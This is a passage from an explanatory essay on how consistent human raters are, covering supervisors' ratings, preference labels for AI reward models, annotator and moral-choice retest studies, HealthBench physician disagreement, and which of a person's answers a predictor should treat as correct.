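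LeBreton, Scherer and James argued in 2014 that 0.52 appears too low. Shen, Cucina and colleagues replied in *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings* (2014) that other estimates ranged from 0.45 to 0.60 and that they knew of no evidence that contradicted 0.52. Some critics say that 0.52 is the wrong quantity, because two managers may each be reliable judges of different parts of a job. One might notice an employee's sales and the other the employee's help to colleagues, so their disagreement wouldn't be error. Shen and colleagues answered that a company hires people for the good of the whole organisation, so it should care about what its managers' ratings have in common.

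That answer is reasonable for a company choosing a hiring test, but weaker for a system that must predict one particular manager, because its predictions have to reflect that manager's lasting priorities.

Newer evidence supports the claim that 0.52 is too low, at least for most jobs. *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, 2023) points out that older averages include mismatched pairs of raters, such as an employee's direct supervisor and a more senior leader. In 22 samples where both raters directly supervised the employee, average reliability was 0.65. It was 0.60 for ratings employers used in practice and 0.67 for ratings researchers collected.

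Zhou, Sackett and colleagues (2024), in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, also estimated average reliability at 0.65, using 132 samples and a method that prevents a few large studies from dominating the average. Winny Shen, who led the defence of 0.52, is a co-author. Reliability was 0.57 for managerial jobs and 0.68 for other jobs, so Zhou and colleagues advise against using any single average and recommend an estimate for the particular job or organisation.

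### What a corrected validity means

The dispute matters because psychologists use reliability to "correct" the measured validity of hiring methods:

corrected validity = measured validity / √reliability

This is the formula for Spearman's limit in reverse. It estimates how strongly a method would correlate with performance ratings that contained no noise. In the figures that Shen and colleagues use, structured interviews have a validity of 0.37 before this correction. The corrected value depends on the reliability that the researcher assumes:

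| Assumed reliability of managers' ratings | Corrected validity of structured interviews |
|---|---|
| 0.52 (1996 estimate) | 0.51 |
| 0.57 (managerial jobs, 2024) | 0.49 |
| 0.65 (overall average, 2024) | 0.46 |
| 0.68 (other jobs, 2024) | 0.45 |
| 0.80 (a higher value, for comparison) | 0.41 |

The less reliable a researcher assumes the ratings are, the better a hiring method looks. Shen and colleagues note that this assumption doesn't affect which method comes out best, because it multiplies every method's validity by the same number.

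A different correction did change the ranking. Employers rate the performance only of people they have hired, who usually vary less than applicants do, and this weakens the measured correlation. SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, describes a 2022 reanalysis in which Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that researchers had been overcorrecting for this. They estimated a validity of 0.42 for structured interviews, which ranked first, and 0.31 for tests of cognitive ability. Older estimates had put both at 0.51. The 0.37 in the example already includes the older correction, so it is probably too high as well.

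Whichever reliability is right, a corrected validity is a correlation with an ideal rating, roughly the average opinion of an unlimited number of managers, which no employee ever receives. With a corrected validity of 0.51, structured interviews would account for 26% of the variance in this ideal rating, but they account for only 14% of the variance in the ratings individual managers actually give. Shen and colleagues agree that researchers who want to explain the actual ratings shouldn't correct for unreliability.

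Likewise, when a model predicts overseers' ratings of an AI system, its corrected score estimates how well it tracks what those ratings have in common, including any bias the overseers share.

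## Labels used to train and grade AI systems

Developers use people's ratings of an AI model's answers to train or test the model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether chatbots should use what they remember about a person, collected ratings in a common format. Participants saw one of their own past questions with two answers side by side and said which they would rather receive. Each choice, called a preference label, rated one answer "much better" or "slightly better" than the other, or the two "about the same".

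A reward model turns these labels into scores. It gives every answer a number, R, and the gap between two answers' numbers sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(R_B − R_A))

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If 70% of labels favour A over B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If 99% favour A, the gap is about 4.6. Inconsistent labellers and divided groups both narrow the gap. Seven people who always choose A and three who always choose B produce the same scores as ten people who each choose A 70% of the time. The basic formula also ignores strength of preference, so "slightly better" counts as much as "much better". Developers usually collect only one or a few labels per pair, so the reward model has to estimate a figure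 like the 70% from similar pairs.

### How often two people agree

In 2022, OpenAI reported that the people who labelled training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A separate group, whose labels OpenAI did not use for training, agreed 77% of the time. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, its researchers had also agreed with each other about 73% of the time. At Anthropic, researchers and hired labellers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, while choosing at random would produce 50% agreement.

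Agreement on this sort of question hasn't obviously improved since. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, for a kappa of about 0.43. Kappa was about 0.5 for reports on law and science and 0.35 for the arts.

The paper calls 71.4% a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels, making the mistake that Richie and colleagues documented. The formula for an unnamed person gives a best possible accuracy of between 71% and 83% for predicting one expert's choice, and the limit for predicting a majority vote could be higher. The paper's model reached 66%, so it may have had much more room to improve than the paper suggests.

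Agreement depends heavily on the question. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed only 56% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people agreed on whether a model's reply had broken one specific rule for 80 of 90 replies (89%, kappa 0.76). Pathologists also repeated their own judgments far more often when they counted stained cells than when they decided whether a tissue sample showed atypia.

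Consistency also depends on who answers. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had people rate chatbots' replies to users who wanted emotional support. For how well a reply soothed the user, agreement between experts was 0.80 on a version of kappa for rating scales. The reliability of a single lay rating, a closely related measure, was 0.27. For how far a reply endorsed the user, the expert figure was 0.40, though this is very uncertain, and the lay figure was 0.08. With a reliability of 0.08, no prediction could correlate with one lay person's ratings at more than about 0.28.

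### Asking the same person again

Developers rarely find out how often a labeller would repeat an answer. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported retest agreement, mostly on machine translation. Fifteen of the 56 didn't give enough information to work out how much time passed between the two answers. In most of the others, labellers answered the question again within the same session, when they could still remember their first answer.

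Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own test with a two-week gap. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 short texts for each of four tasks, twice. The ceilings in this table follow from the formulas for two or three options:

| Task | Options | Retest agreement | Ceiling, named person | Between-person agreement | Ceiling, unnamed person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 2 | 74% | 74–85% | 68% | 68–80% |
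| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 3 | 69% | 69–82% | 64% | 64–78% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 3 | 73% | 73–85% | 59% | 59–74% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 2 | 81% | 81–89% | 76% | 76–86% |

Across all four tasks, people matched their own earlier answers 74.2% of the time and other people's answers 66.7% of the time. They disagreed with themselves about three quarters as often as with each other, which is close to the pathologists' ratio for atypia.

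Abercrombie and colleagues chose unusually hard texts, which earlier labellers had disagreed about, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary text. But a few careless workers can't explain the inconsistency, since even the most consistent person repeated only 81.5% of their answers, and the least consistent repeated 67.5%. Two researchers tried to sort the texts into ambiguous, subjective and straightforward, but they often disagreed, and the final categories didn't predict which texts people would label inconsistently.

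*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small retest of people's choices between two AI answers. Ten participants came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons in total without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly better".

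With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The 32% that changed includes moves to "about the same" as well as reversals.

The researchers responded by training and testing their reward model only on the 291 pairs labeled "much better". This probably gives cleaner labels, but it leaves out more than half of the 673 usable preferences. The model's test score therefore doesn't measure how well it predicts close calls, which an AI system that relies on predicted preferences must also handle.

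### Four hundred people and six kidney decisions

A much larger repeat study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), asked about moral choices instead of AI answers. People chose which of two invented patients should receive a kidney, the sort of judgment developers might use to train a system for allocating transplants. Each session had 60 choices, and the same six came up twice in every session. The study rearranged the patients and their details each time so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and so answered each repeated question six to ten times.

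On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They did so least often when nearly all the facts favoured one patient.

These figures measure how often people depart from their usual answer, while the smaller studies measured how often two answers from the same person differ. That makes these figures look better. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give two different answers 32% of the time when asked twice (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Because some people depart more often than others, an average of 20% corresponds to retest disagreement of between 20% and 32%. On the hardest questions, these people may have been about as inconsistent as the crowdworkers.

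The share of a person's answers that match their usual answer estimates the highest accuracy possible when predicting that particular person, because the best predictor always gives their usual answer. For these questions, that ceiling is about 80% to 94%. The estimate is slightly too high, because a small number of answers can make people look more consistent than they are. Someone who answered by tossing a coin six times would appear to give their usual answer 66% of the time on average, though the true rate is 50%.

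Some of the variation came from participants changing how they made their choices. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and a person's models for two sessions matched less closely the further apart the sessions were. Some participants seemed to consider fewer facts about the patients over time, while others varied without any clear direction. A predictor could learn the shift toward fewer facts from recent answers, but not the variation that had no clear direction.

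Experts can be inconsistent too. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven labels of the expert's own invention, such as "disruption" or "return". When the expert repeated the work five weeks to ten months later, the boundaries were in similar places (kappa of 0.47 to 0.73), but the labels often differed (0.17 to 0.29). In two of the myths, the same label often began one step earlier or later than before. The study covers only one expert, but the same pattern is plausible elsewhere. A reviewer who reads an AI agent's log twice might stop at the same suspicious step both times but call it "careless" the first time and "deceptive" the second.

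### Looking for accidental repeats

Most collections of AI labels were not designed to ask the same person the same question twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two of them, PRISM and PluriHarms, for questions that the same person had happened to answer more than once. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how harmful various requests to a chatbot were.

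The search used a program that converts each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, with similar lists for similar prompts. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, two prompts counted as near-identical if they scored at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, roughly the standard deviation of one person's rating differences. By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

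Neither percentage is a retest result. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same reply and the same prompt, and a consistent person may well score two different replies differently. In PluriHarms, the search found seven pairs of prompts, and four differed in ways that ought to affect the rating. For example, both prompts in one pair requested a story about cruelty to a cat, but one was more graphic. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, people had rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as Ghafouri and colleagues thought they should.

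The stricter comparisons are more convincing. In 44 cases, one person scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt twice, and the scores were 15 to 90 points apart. One person wrote "Hello" three times, received the same friendly greeting and offer of help each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The matching doesn't seem to have accounted for the earlier conversation. That might justify different scores for a reply to "thank you", but it is less likely to explain the "Hello" scores, because a greeting normally comes first. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many identical replies received similar scores, so these cases don't show how often people were inconsistent.

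PluriHarms does give a rate for three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, one person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. The three pairs behaved quite differently:

| Request | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' education at Goldman Sachs | 6 | 6 | 5% |
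| How to examine an app for security flaws | 48 | 49 | 22% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 80 | 65 | 24% |

Almost everyone considered the Goldman Sachs questions harmless, so there was little room for disagreement. Without that pair, the overall rate rises to 23%.

On the reactor question, the group as a whole reacted more strongly to the wording about "ignoring alarms" than to the one about suppressing automatic shutdown. One person rated them 100 and 0. A predictor can learn a shared reaction like this because it is given the wording too. On the security question, some people's ratings rose and others' fell, and the average hardly changed, so a predictor could predict little of this change without knowing more about each person.

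### Answers with no opinion behind them

Someone who scores the same greeting 10 one time and 100 another may have no view about it. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to the answers they gave at another time. Many respondents seemed to have no settled opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

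A constructed preference is a view that a person forms only when asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often put a preference together from whatever considerations come to mind, so a small change in the question can change the answer. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% death rate.

One PRISM participant scored the same chatbot answer 87 and later 54. The answer was neutral on whether Kanye West is a good role model, and it could reasonably seem balanced or evasive.

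The reason a person's answers vary affects what a predictor can learn. Someone who picks answer A in 75% of situations has a real but weak preference, and a model can learn that rate. If the choice depends on which consideration the wording brings to mind, a model given the wording may predict the choice even better. If the person has no real opinion on the question (a non-attitude), a model can't learn what they want from their answers, though it may still learn habits such as clicking the first option.

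Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 PRISM cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes in using the scale and one as a real but unsettled opinion. They selected these cases because the scores were inconsistent, and they acknowledge that the results therefore can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among preference labels in general. The categories also depend on judgment. For example, the researchers classified every inconsistent score for a greeting or a thank-you as a non-attitude because they judged that nobody could plausibly have a preference about such a reply.

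A simpler explanation for the inconsistency is inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that it persisted among people who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently, and that it varied with the wording and the type of content. That is a reasonable answer for the harm ratings but a weak one for "Hello", since someone can pass an attention check and still score a greeting carelessly.

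The kidney study is better evidence that inattention isn't the whole explanation. All 404 people passed every attention check, and they departed from their usual answers much more often on hard choices than on easy ones. If they had just answered at random now and then, whatever the question, the two rates would have been equal. Such carelessness can therefore explain no more than the lowest rate, about 6%.

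### Noise that doesn't average out

When Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms annotators in half by consistency, the less consistent half rated requests 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Averaging ratings doesn't cancel out errors that mostly make requests look safer.

Unsteady answers can lower an average rating even when people's underlying views are the same. On a harm scale from 0 to 100, someone whose settled view is 95 can err upward by at most 5 points but downward by as much as 95. If that person answers at random one time in five, their average falls to 86. A large group of such people would also average 86, so the noise in individual answers biases the group average. A predictor that learned these averages would underestimate the harm of the requests that people consider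 most dangerous.

However, the measure of inconsistency here compares how widely a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how widely they vary over random sets of prompts. It doesn't compare repeated ratings of the same prompt. Someone who distinguishes mild requests about self-harm from serious ones will look less consistent than someone who gives all of them 100, and will also have a lower average. Part of the 13-point gap may therefore reflect finer distinctions instead of unsteady answers.

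Removing the less consistent people can change the outcome of a vote. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and recorded whether a majority rated each of the dataset's 150 requests above 50. The verdict changed for 17 requests (about 11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 requests when they drew only from the less consistent half. Their headline figure, that filtering out inconsistent people flips 18.6% of verdicts, seems to add the two counts together, since 28 is 18.7% of 150.

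Developers couldn't easily screen out such people in advance, because age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether the remaining labels would produce a better reward model.

### Physicians who grade medical chatbots

In HealthBench, a test of how well AI models answer health questions, physicians judge whether a reply meets a particular criterion, such as telling the user to seek emergency care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes/no judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case combines a conversation, a reply and a criterion, and most cases were judged by two physicians.

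Two physicians who judged the same case disagreed about 22% of the time, so the best possible accuracy in predicting an unnamed physician's answer is between 78% and 87%. Physicians said "yes" in 77% of their judgments, so always predicting "yes" would be right 77% of the time. Even the best possible predictor would do only 1 to 10 percentage points better.

Borgohain and Mariathas also attribute 2.4% of the variance in the judgments to physicians' general leniency and 15.8% to the choice of criterion. They interpret the remaining 81.8% as pattern noise and occasion noise, which would mean that physicians' judgments are mostly noise.

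That interpretation is wrong because their statistical model has no term for the reply being rated, so the remainder includes real differences between good and bad replies. The formula for pattern noise that Kejriwal and colleagues criticized has a similar problem.

The disagreement rate gives a better estimate. For yes/no answers, the average variance within cases is half the disagreement rate of 0.22, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.181, so about 61% of it is disagreement about the same case:

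| Source of variance | Published split | Corrected split |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' general leniency | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Differences between criteria | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Other differences between cases | – | about 23% |
| Other disagreement about the same case | – | about 59% |
| Remainder | 81.8% | – |

The corrected figure is still large, and a single physician's judgment has a reliability of only about 0.39. Differences in leniency matter much less here than among the American federal judges, where they accounted for 21% of the variance in prison time. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so correcting for strict and lenient graders would barely help.

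The 59% could come from lasting differences between physicians or from the same physician answering differently on different days. The dataset can't separate the two because nobody in it judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that the day-to-day variation, or occasion noise, might make up 20% to 40% of their remainder, but they base this on the pathologists who repeated only 53% of their atypia diagnoses, and those pathologists were doing a very different task.

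In routine use, HealthBench replaces the physicians with an AI grader, GPT-4.1, which decides whether each reply meets each criterion. Measured against the physicians' judgments, the grader's macro F1 score is 0.709. Macro F1 averages how well the grader identifies replies that meet a criterion and how well it identifies replies that don't, giving both equal weight even though failures are rarer. Always answering "yes" would score about 0.44. By a rough calculation from the rates above, one physician scored against another would get about 0.69.

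Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that disagreement among physicians probably explains the grader's score better than any weakness in the grader. Disagreement does limit the score, but a grader can score as well as a second physician and still be below that limit.

Some of the disagreement may be avoidable. A separate panel of physicians marked which HealthBench conversations were unclear or lacked important information, and which raised questions that medicine hasn't settled. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where information was missing or unclear, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2% where the panel marked no uncertainty.

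Genuine medical ambiguity made no difference. The physicians were judging a reply, not choosing a treatment, and two who disagree about the best treatment can still agree that the reply makes clear the evidence is mixed.

The effect of missing information on disagreement may be partly due to the criteria physicians applied. They disagreed most, in 30% of cases, on criteria about whether a reply should have asked for more context, and these criteria probably apply most often to conversations where context is missing. Missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but it is one of the few causes a developer can address. For example, if an AI agent asks a reviewer to approve deleting a folder, it can list the folder's contents and say whether a backup exists, so that reviewers don't each have to guess.

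## Which of a person's possible answers should count as correct

Better information settles some disagreements between reviewers, but not all of them. Suppose someone on a local news site posts a comment telling a councillor, "We all know where you park." Reviewers must decide whether to remove it as a threat. In a large pool of reviewers, 60% would say yes. One of them, Maya, says yes on 70% of the occasions when she sees it afresh. Developers could aim a predictor at any of five targets:

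| Target | Correct answer for this comment | How to score a predictor |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Yes or no, whatever reviewers think | Against the fact, once someone establishes it |
| The spread of answers | 60% yes | By how far its stated probability is from 60% |
| A designated person or panel | Whatever Maya or the panel decides | Against their actual decisions |
| A considered answer | What Maya would decide after long thought | Against a sample of cases that she studies at length |
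| No answer | None, because Maya has no opinion | By whether it abstains |

A predictor that gives "yes" a probability of 70% would be exactly right about Maya and slightly wrong about the pool. It might also favor the wrong answer about whether the comment was a threat.

### A fact that people report with error

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish predictive judgments, which can be checked against an outcome, from evaluative judgments, which can't. Whether this commenter will go on to harass the councillor is a predictive question, while whether the comment is too menacing for a public forum is an evaluative one. The moderation question mixes the two, so a reviewer who answers no may think that the commenter is harmless or that a forum should tolerate some menace.

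If the target is a fact, any answer that differs from it is wrong, however many people give it. If the commenter was harmless, 60% of reviewers are wrong, and so is a predictor that copies the majority. But a predictor can also be more accurate than the reviewers, and researchers can show that it is.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people and an AI checking facts in AI outputs. Combining the two sets of ratings according to the AI's confidence gave better results than using either alone. If the study had defined the human ratings as correct, no other method could have scored higher than they did. People also relied too heavily on an AI assistant that displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, while an assistant that displayed only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. If the reviewer's answer counts as correct, an assistant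 looks accurate whenever the reviewer copies its verdict, even when that verdict is wrong.

One way to find out whether reviewers disagree about a fact is to tell them what turned out to be true. If they learn that the commenter was the councillor's brother making a joke and still split 60 to 40, they disagree about something else, so the fact was the wrong target for prediction.

### The spread of answers

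In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), the computer scientists Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty called it a myth that every item has one correct label. They argued that disagreement can reveal that a sentence is ambiguous or that the categories fit it badly. Later researchers, including Federico Cabitza and Valerio Basile, developed this idea into perspectivism. Perspectivists want developers to keep every annotator's label instead of taking a majority vote, because people's different experiences may lead them to judge things like hate speech differently.

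On this view, the right forecast for the comment is 60%, and any deviation from it is an error. Squared error suits this target because a forecast of 60% gets the best expected score.

However, very different pools of reviewers can produce the same 60%:

| Pool | Two reviewers disagree | One reviewer gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% always say yes and 40% always say no | 48% | 0% |
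| Three quarters say yes 70% of the time, the rest 30% of the time | 48% | 42% |
| Everyone says yes 60% of the time | 48% | 48% |

In the first pool, the spread reflects people's settled perspectives. In the middle pool, where everyone is as unsteady as Maya, only an eighth of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, and in the last pool none of it does. A dataset with one label per person can't distinguish these pools, even if it keeps every label, but retesting the same people can. Retests are the best evidence on whether a spread is worth preserving. A spread that shrinks once reviewers have the missing information, as the disagreement among HealthBench's physicians might, also counts against this target.

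### How stable moral judgments are

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran an earlier and smaller version of Keswani and colleagues' kidney experiment. Their second study analysed 52 people over as many as ten sessions and used the same method of repeating six choices. On the three easy choices, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three hard ones they did so 86% to 88% of the time. The last two columns of this table are rough calculations from the published averages:

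| Hard choice | Answers favouring the more popular patient | One person gives two different answers | Two people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63% | 21% | 47% |
| Second | 53% | 20% | 50% |
| Third | 72% | 18% | 40% |

People contradicted themselves less than half as often as they contradicted each other, so more than half of the disagreement between them was lasting. The group split almost evenly on the second choice, yet more than half of the participants gave their usual answer at least 90% of the time. These results are closer to the first invented pool than to the other two, and they are good evidence for the perspectivists, at least on choices about kidneys.

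Boerstler and colleagues also fitted models to people's choices and tested how often pairs of models agreed across all possible choices. Models of the same person fitted to different sessions agreed 80% of the time, and models of different people, each fitted to all of a person's sessions, agreed 73% of the time. The single-session models were noisier because they had less data, about 60 choices each. Even single-session models fitted to an artificial rule that never changed agreed only 89% of the time. The true gap between self-agreement and agreement with others is therefore probably wider than seven points.

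Haste doesn't seem to explain the wavering. On the second hard choice, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds on average) than when they gave it (9.1 seconds). They also wavered more when the two patients were nearly equal under the weights implied by their other choices.

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren, 2022) describes a retest of a different kind of moral question, run by Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Participants rated whether someone should sacrifice one person to save several others, then rated the same dilemmas again about a week later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. People changed their rating 49% of the time and switched sides 14% of the time. These dilemmas are deliberately hard, but Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* found that answers to two general questionnaires about morality were similarly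 stable.

Rehren argues that two incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances can't both be correct, so philosophers shouldn't build moral theories on judgments that shift like this. This assumes that there is a moral fact, which people report with error. Someone who only wants to predict the spread of answers has to predict the shifts too.

### A named person or a jury

A moderator who knows that 60% of reviewers would remove a comment still doesn't know whether to remove it. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) argues that anyone who has to act on a disagreement needs to know who disagrees and why, and should then choose openly whose view prevails. Ordinary training makes that choice implicitly by taking a majority vote, which favours the largest group among the people who happened to label the data.

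The system learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. A moderator specifies a jury, for example six men and six women with equal numbers from four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators who match, predicts each one's rating and combines the results. Its predictions of individual jurors' toxicity ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

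Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for this system. They gave non-white people 2.9 times as much representation as the original dataset did, and the new juries changed 14% of the classifications.

Suppose that, for the comment about the parking space, half of the pool have received threats and say yes 75% of the time, while the others say yes 45% of the time. A jury of twelve with six from each group averages 60%, like the pool. With one from the first group and eleven from the second, the average falls to 47.5%, and the more likely verdict is to leave the comment up. Gordon and colleagues' software can search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision, which at least shows moderators how much depends on their choice of jury.

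Once someone has chosen a jury to set the correct answer, a predictor is wrong only if it mispredicts how the jurors vote, and nothing about the comment itself can prove the verdict wrong. Evidence can still give reason to doubt the choice of jury. The jurors may have misread the rules, or they may be so inconsistent that they would reverse their verdict if they voted again. If a platform draws panels of five at random from the pool, a panel will vote to remove the comment 68% of the time, and two panels will reach different verdicts 43% of the time.

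If the platform designates Maya alone, even the best predictor will predict her answer incorrectly 30% of the time. These errors don't come from a flaw in the predictor, but they are still a problem for the councillor.

### What the person would say after longer thought

Maya might object that her 70% only describes how she answers in a hurry. If she spent two days on the comment, she might reach one answer and stand by it. The argument for aiming for that answer is that quick reactions are often a poor guide to what people want. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a video lecture that seems useful at first glance but turns out to be full of mistakes when checked carefully.

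Asking a person the same question many times is an easier substitute for having them think about it at length. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) does this for kidney allocation, on the grounds that answers sampled over time are more likely to reflect deeply held views than fleeting ones. Repeated asking would show that Maya usually says yes, but she might still conclude the opposite if she studied the case.

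Christiano gives an exact definition of the more ambitious target in *Implementing our considered judgment*. Suppose Maya has a few days to answer a question and can consult an oracle, J, which instantly answers any other question she puts to it. Call the answers she would reach with its help R[J]. The oracle represents her considered judgment if

J = R[J]

The oracle gives the same answers the person would reach after consulting it, so further reflection doesn't change them. Christiano notes that, by Brouwer's fixed point theorem, at least one such oracle always exists as long as its answers may be random.

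Both qualifications matter. If the answers may be random, the oracle might say yes 70% of the time, and reflection would have done nothing to settle Maya's mind. "At least one" also allows for several. As an artificial example, suppose Maya distrusts herself so much that she just asks the oracle the original question three times and goes with the majority. If the oracle says yes with probability x, she says yes with probability 3x² − 2x³. These probabilities are equal when x is 0, ½ or 1, so an oracle that always says yes and one that always says no would both reflect her considered judgment.

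The starting point then determines the outcome. If Maya starts with a 70% chance of saying yes and repeats the process, that chance rises to 78%, then 88%, and eventually to nearly 100%. A colleague who starts at 30% and reasons the same way ends up near zero.

Few people would reason in such a tight circle, but long chains of questions can also loop back on themselves. Christiano gives the example of a chess position that can recur. Someone who overlooks the loop could reach any verdict on who wins. He hopes that close enough scrutiny would catch such failures, and if it wouldn't, he suggests asking only questions that don't lead back to themselves. His definition also removes occasion noise by holding the person and their surroundings fixed, as if the same two days were repeated for every question. In reality, Maya might read a news story about an assault on a politician on one pair of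 days and a column about free speech on another.

Researchers could test whether real deliberation converges by having the same people think a question through twice, months apart, starting from different material. If their considered answers differed as often as their quick ones, this target would be no more stable than the others.

The retests of moral dilemmas weren't designed to test whether people move towards a considered view, but they offer little evidence of it. If people had been moving towards one, their changes of judgment should have lasted, but when Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked them a third time, the earlier changes tended not to last. Participants who said that thinking or discussion had changed their mind accounted for only a small share of the changes. Even if people did converge on an answer, that alone wouldn't prove it was right. In Litvinova and colleagues' model,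 doctors who gather more of the same misleading evidence become more consistent and more often wrong.

Evans and colleagues tried to build a dataset for training algorithms to predict people's slow judgments from their fast ones. They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, who estimated quantities or assessed politicians' statements. For each political statement, people answered after 30 seconds and could revise their answer twice, taking up to eight minutes in total. The slow answers were significantly more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than the researchers had expected. Differences between people were also hard to distinguish from noise, so the algorithms couldn't learn individual habits. The researchers concluded that the dataset was probably poorly suited to testing such algorithms.

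They could tell that slower answers were better only because the questions had right answers. They point out that even then, the "right answer" about a political statement was just an especially slow judgment by a professional fact-checker. If Maya answers an evaluative question with yes at once and no after two days, no outcome will show which answer was better, so the case for preferring the second depends on trusting the process that produced it.

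Reflection could also lead to several stable answers. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky faced this problem with his proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. As *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes him, the AI should act only on the coherent parts of those wishes. Elsewhere it should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself". For example, it might hide the comment until someone appeals, since a moderator can undo that, rather than ban its author. A participant in the discussion *CEV* objects that agreement becomes harder to find the further one extrapolates people's wishes, and would rather look for agreement before extrapolating.

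### No opinion at all

Maya's 70% might also be a non-attitude, an answer given by someone who has no opinion on the question. In that case, a predictor would be wrong to attribute any view to her. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers exclude such answers or give them less weight.

This is hard to establish from one question. Someone who answers ten times by tossing a coin has a 17% chance of saying yes at least seven times. Researchers would need almost fifty independent answers from Maya to the same question to distinguish a coin toss from a true rate of 70% with reasonable confidence. They have to look for other signs, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking whether answers change with the wording or the order of the options, and whether they fit the person's answers to related questions. Survey results also differ greatly when "I don't know" is an option.

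If Maya's answers pass these checks, she probably has a view, even if it is a weak one. But the checks can't show that two people understood the question differently. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will look consistent. Fixing this requires rewriting the question.

Even if Maya has no opinion, the platform must either leave the comment up or take it down, so somebody has to choose a default rule. Boerstler and colleagues make a similar point about kidney allocation. A person who is indifferent between two patients may choose differently each time without being inconsistent, but the choice still matters to the patients.

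### Whether people are right by definition

Some researchers hold that people have special authority on questions of value. In an Alignment Forum post, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for supervising AI by combining human and AI judgments. One of their reasons was that people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI on human values.

In the comments, Charlie Steiner objected that this works for easy questions but fails on hard ones. People give different answers in different contexts, and they sometimes disagree with their own earlier answers when asked about them. Steiner wrote that this would be a paradox if people were always accurate.

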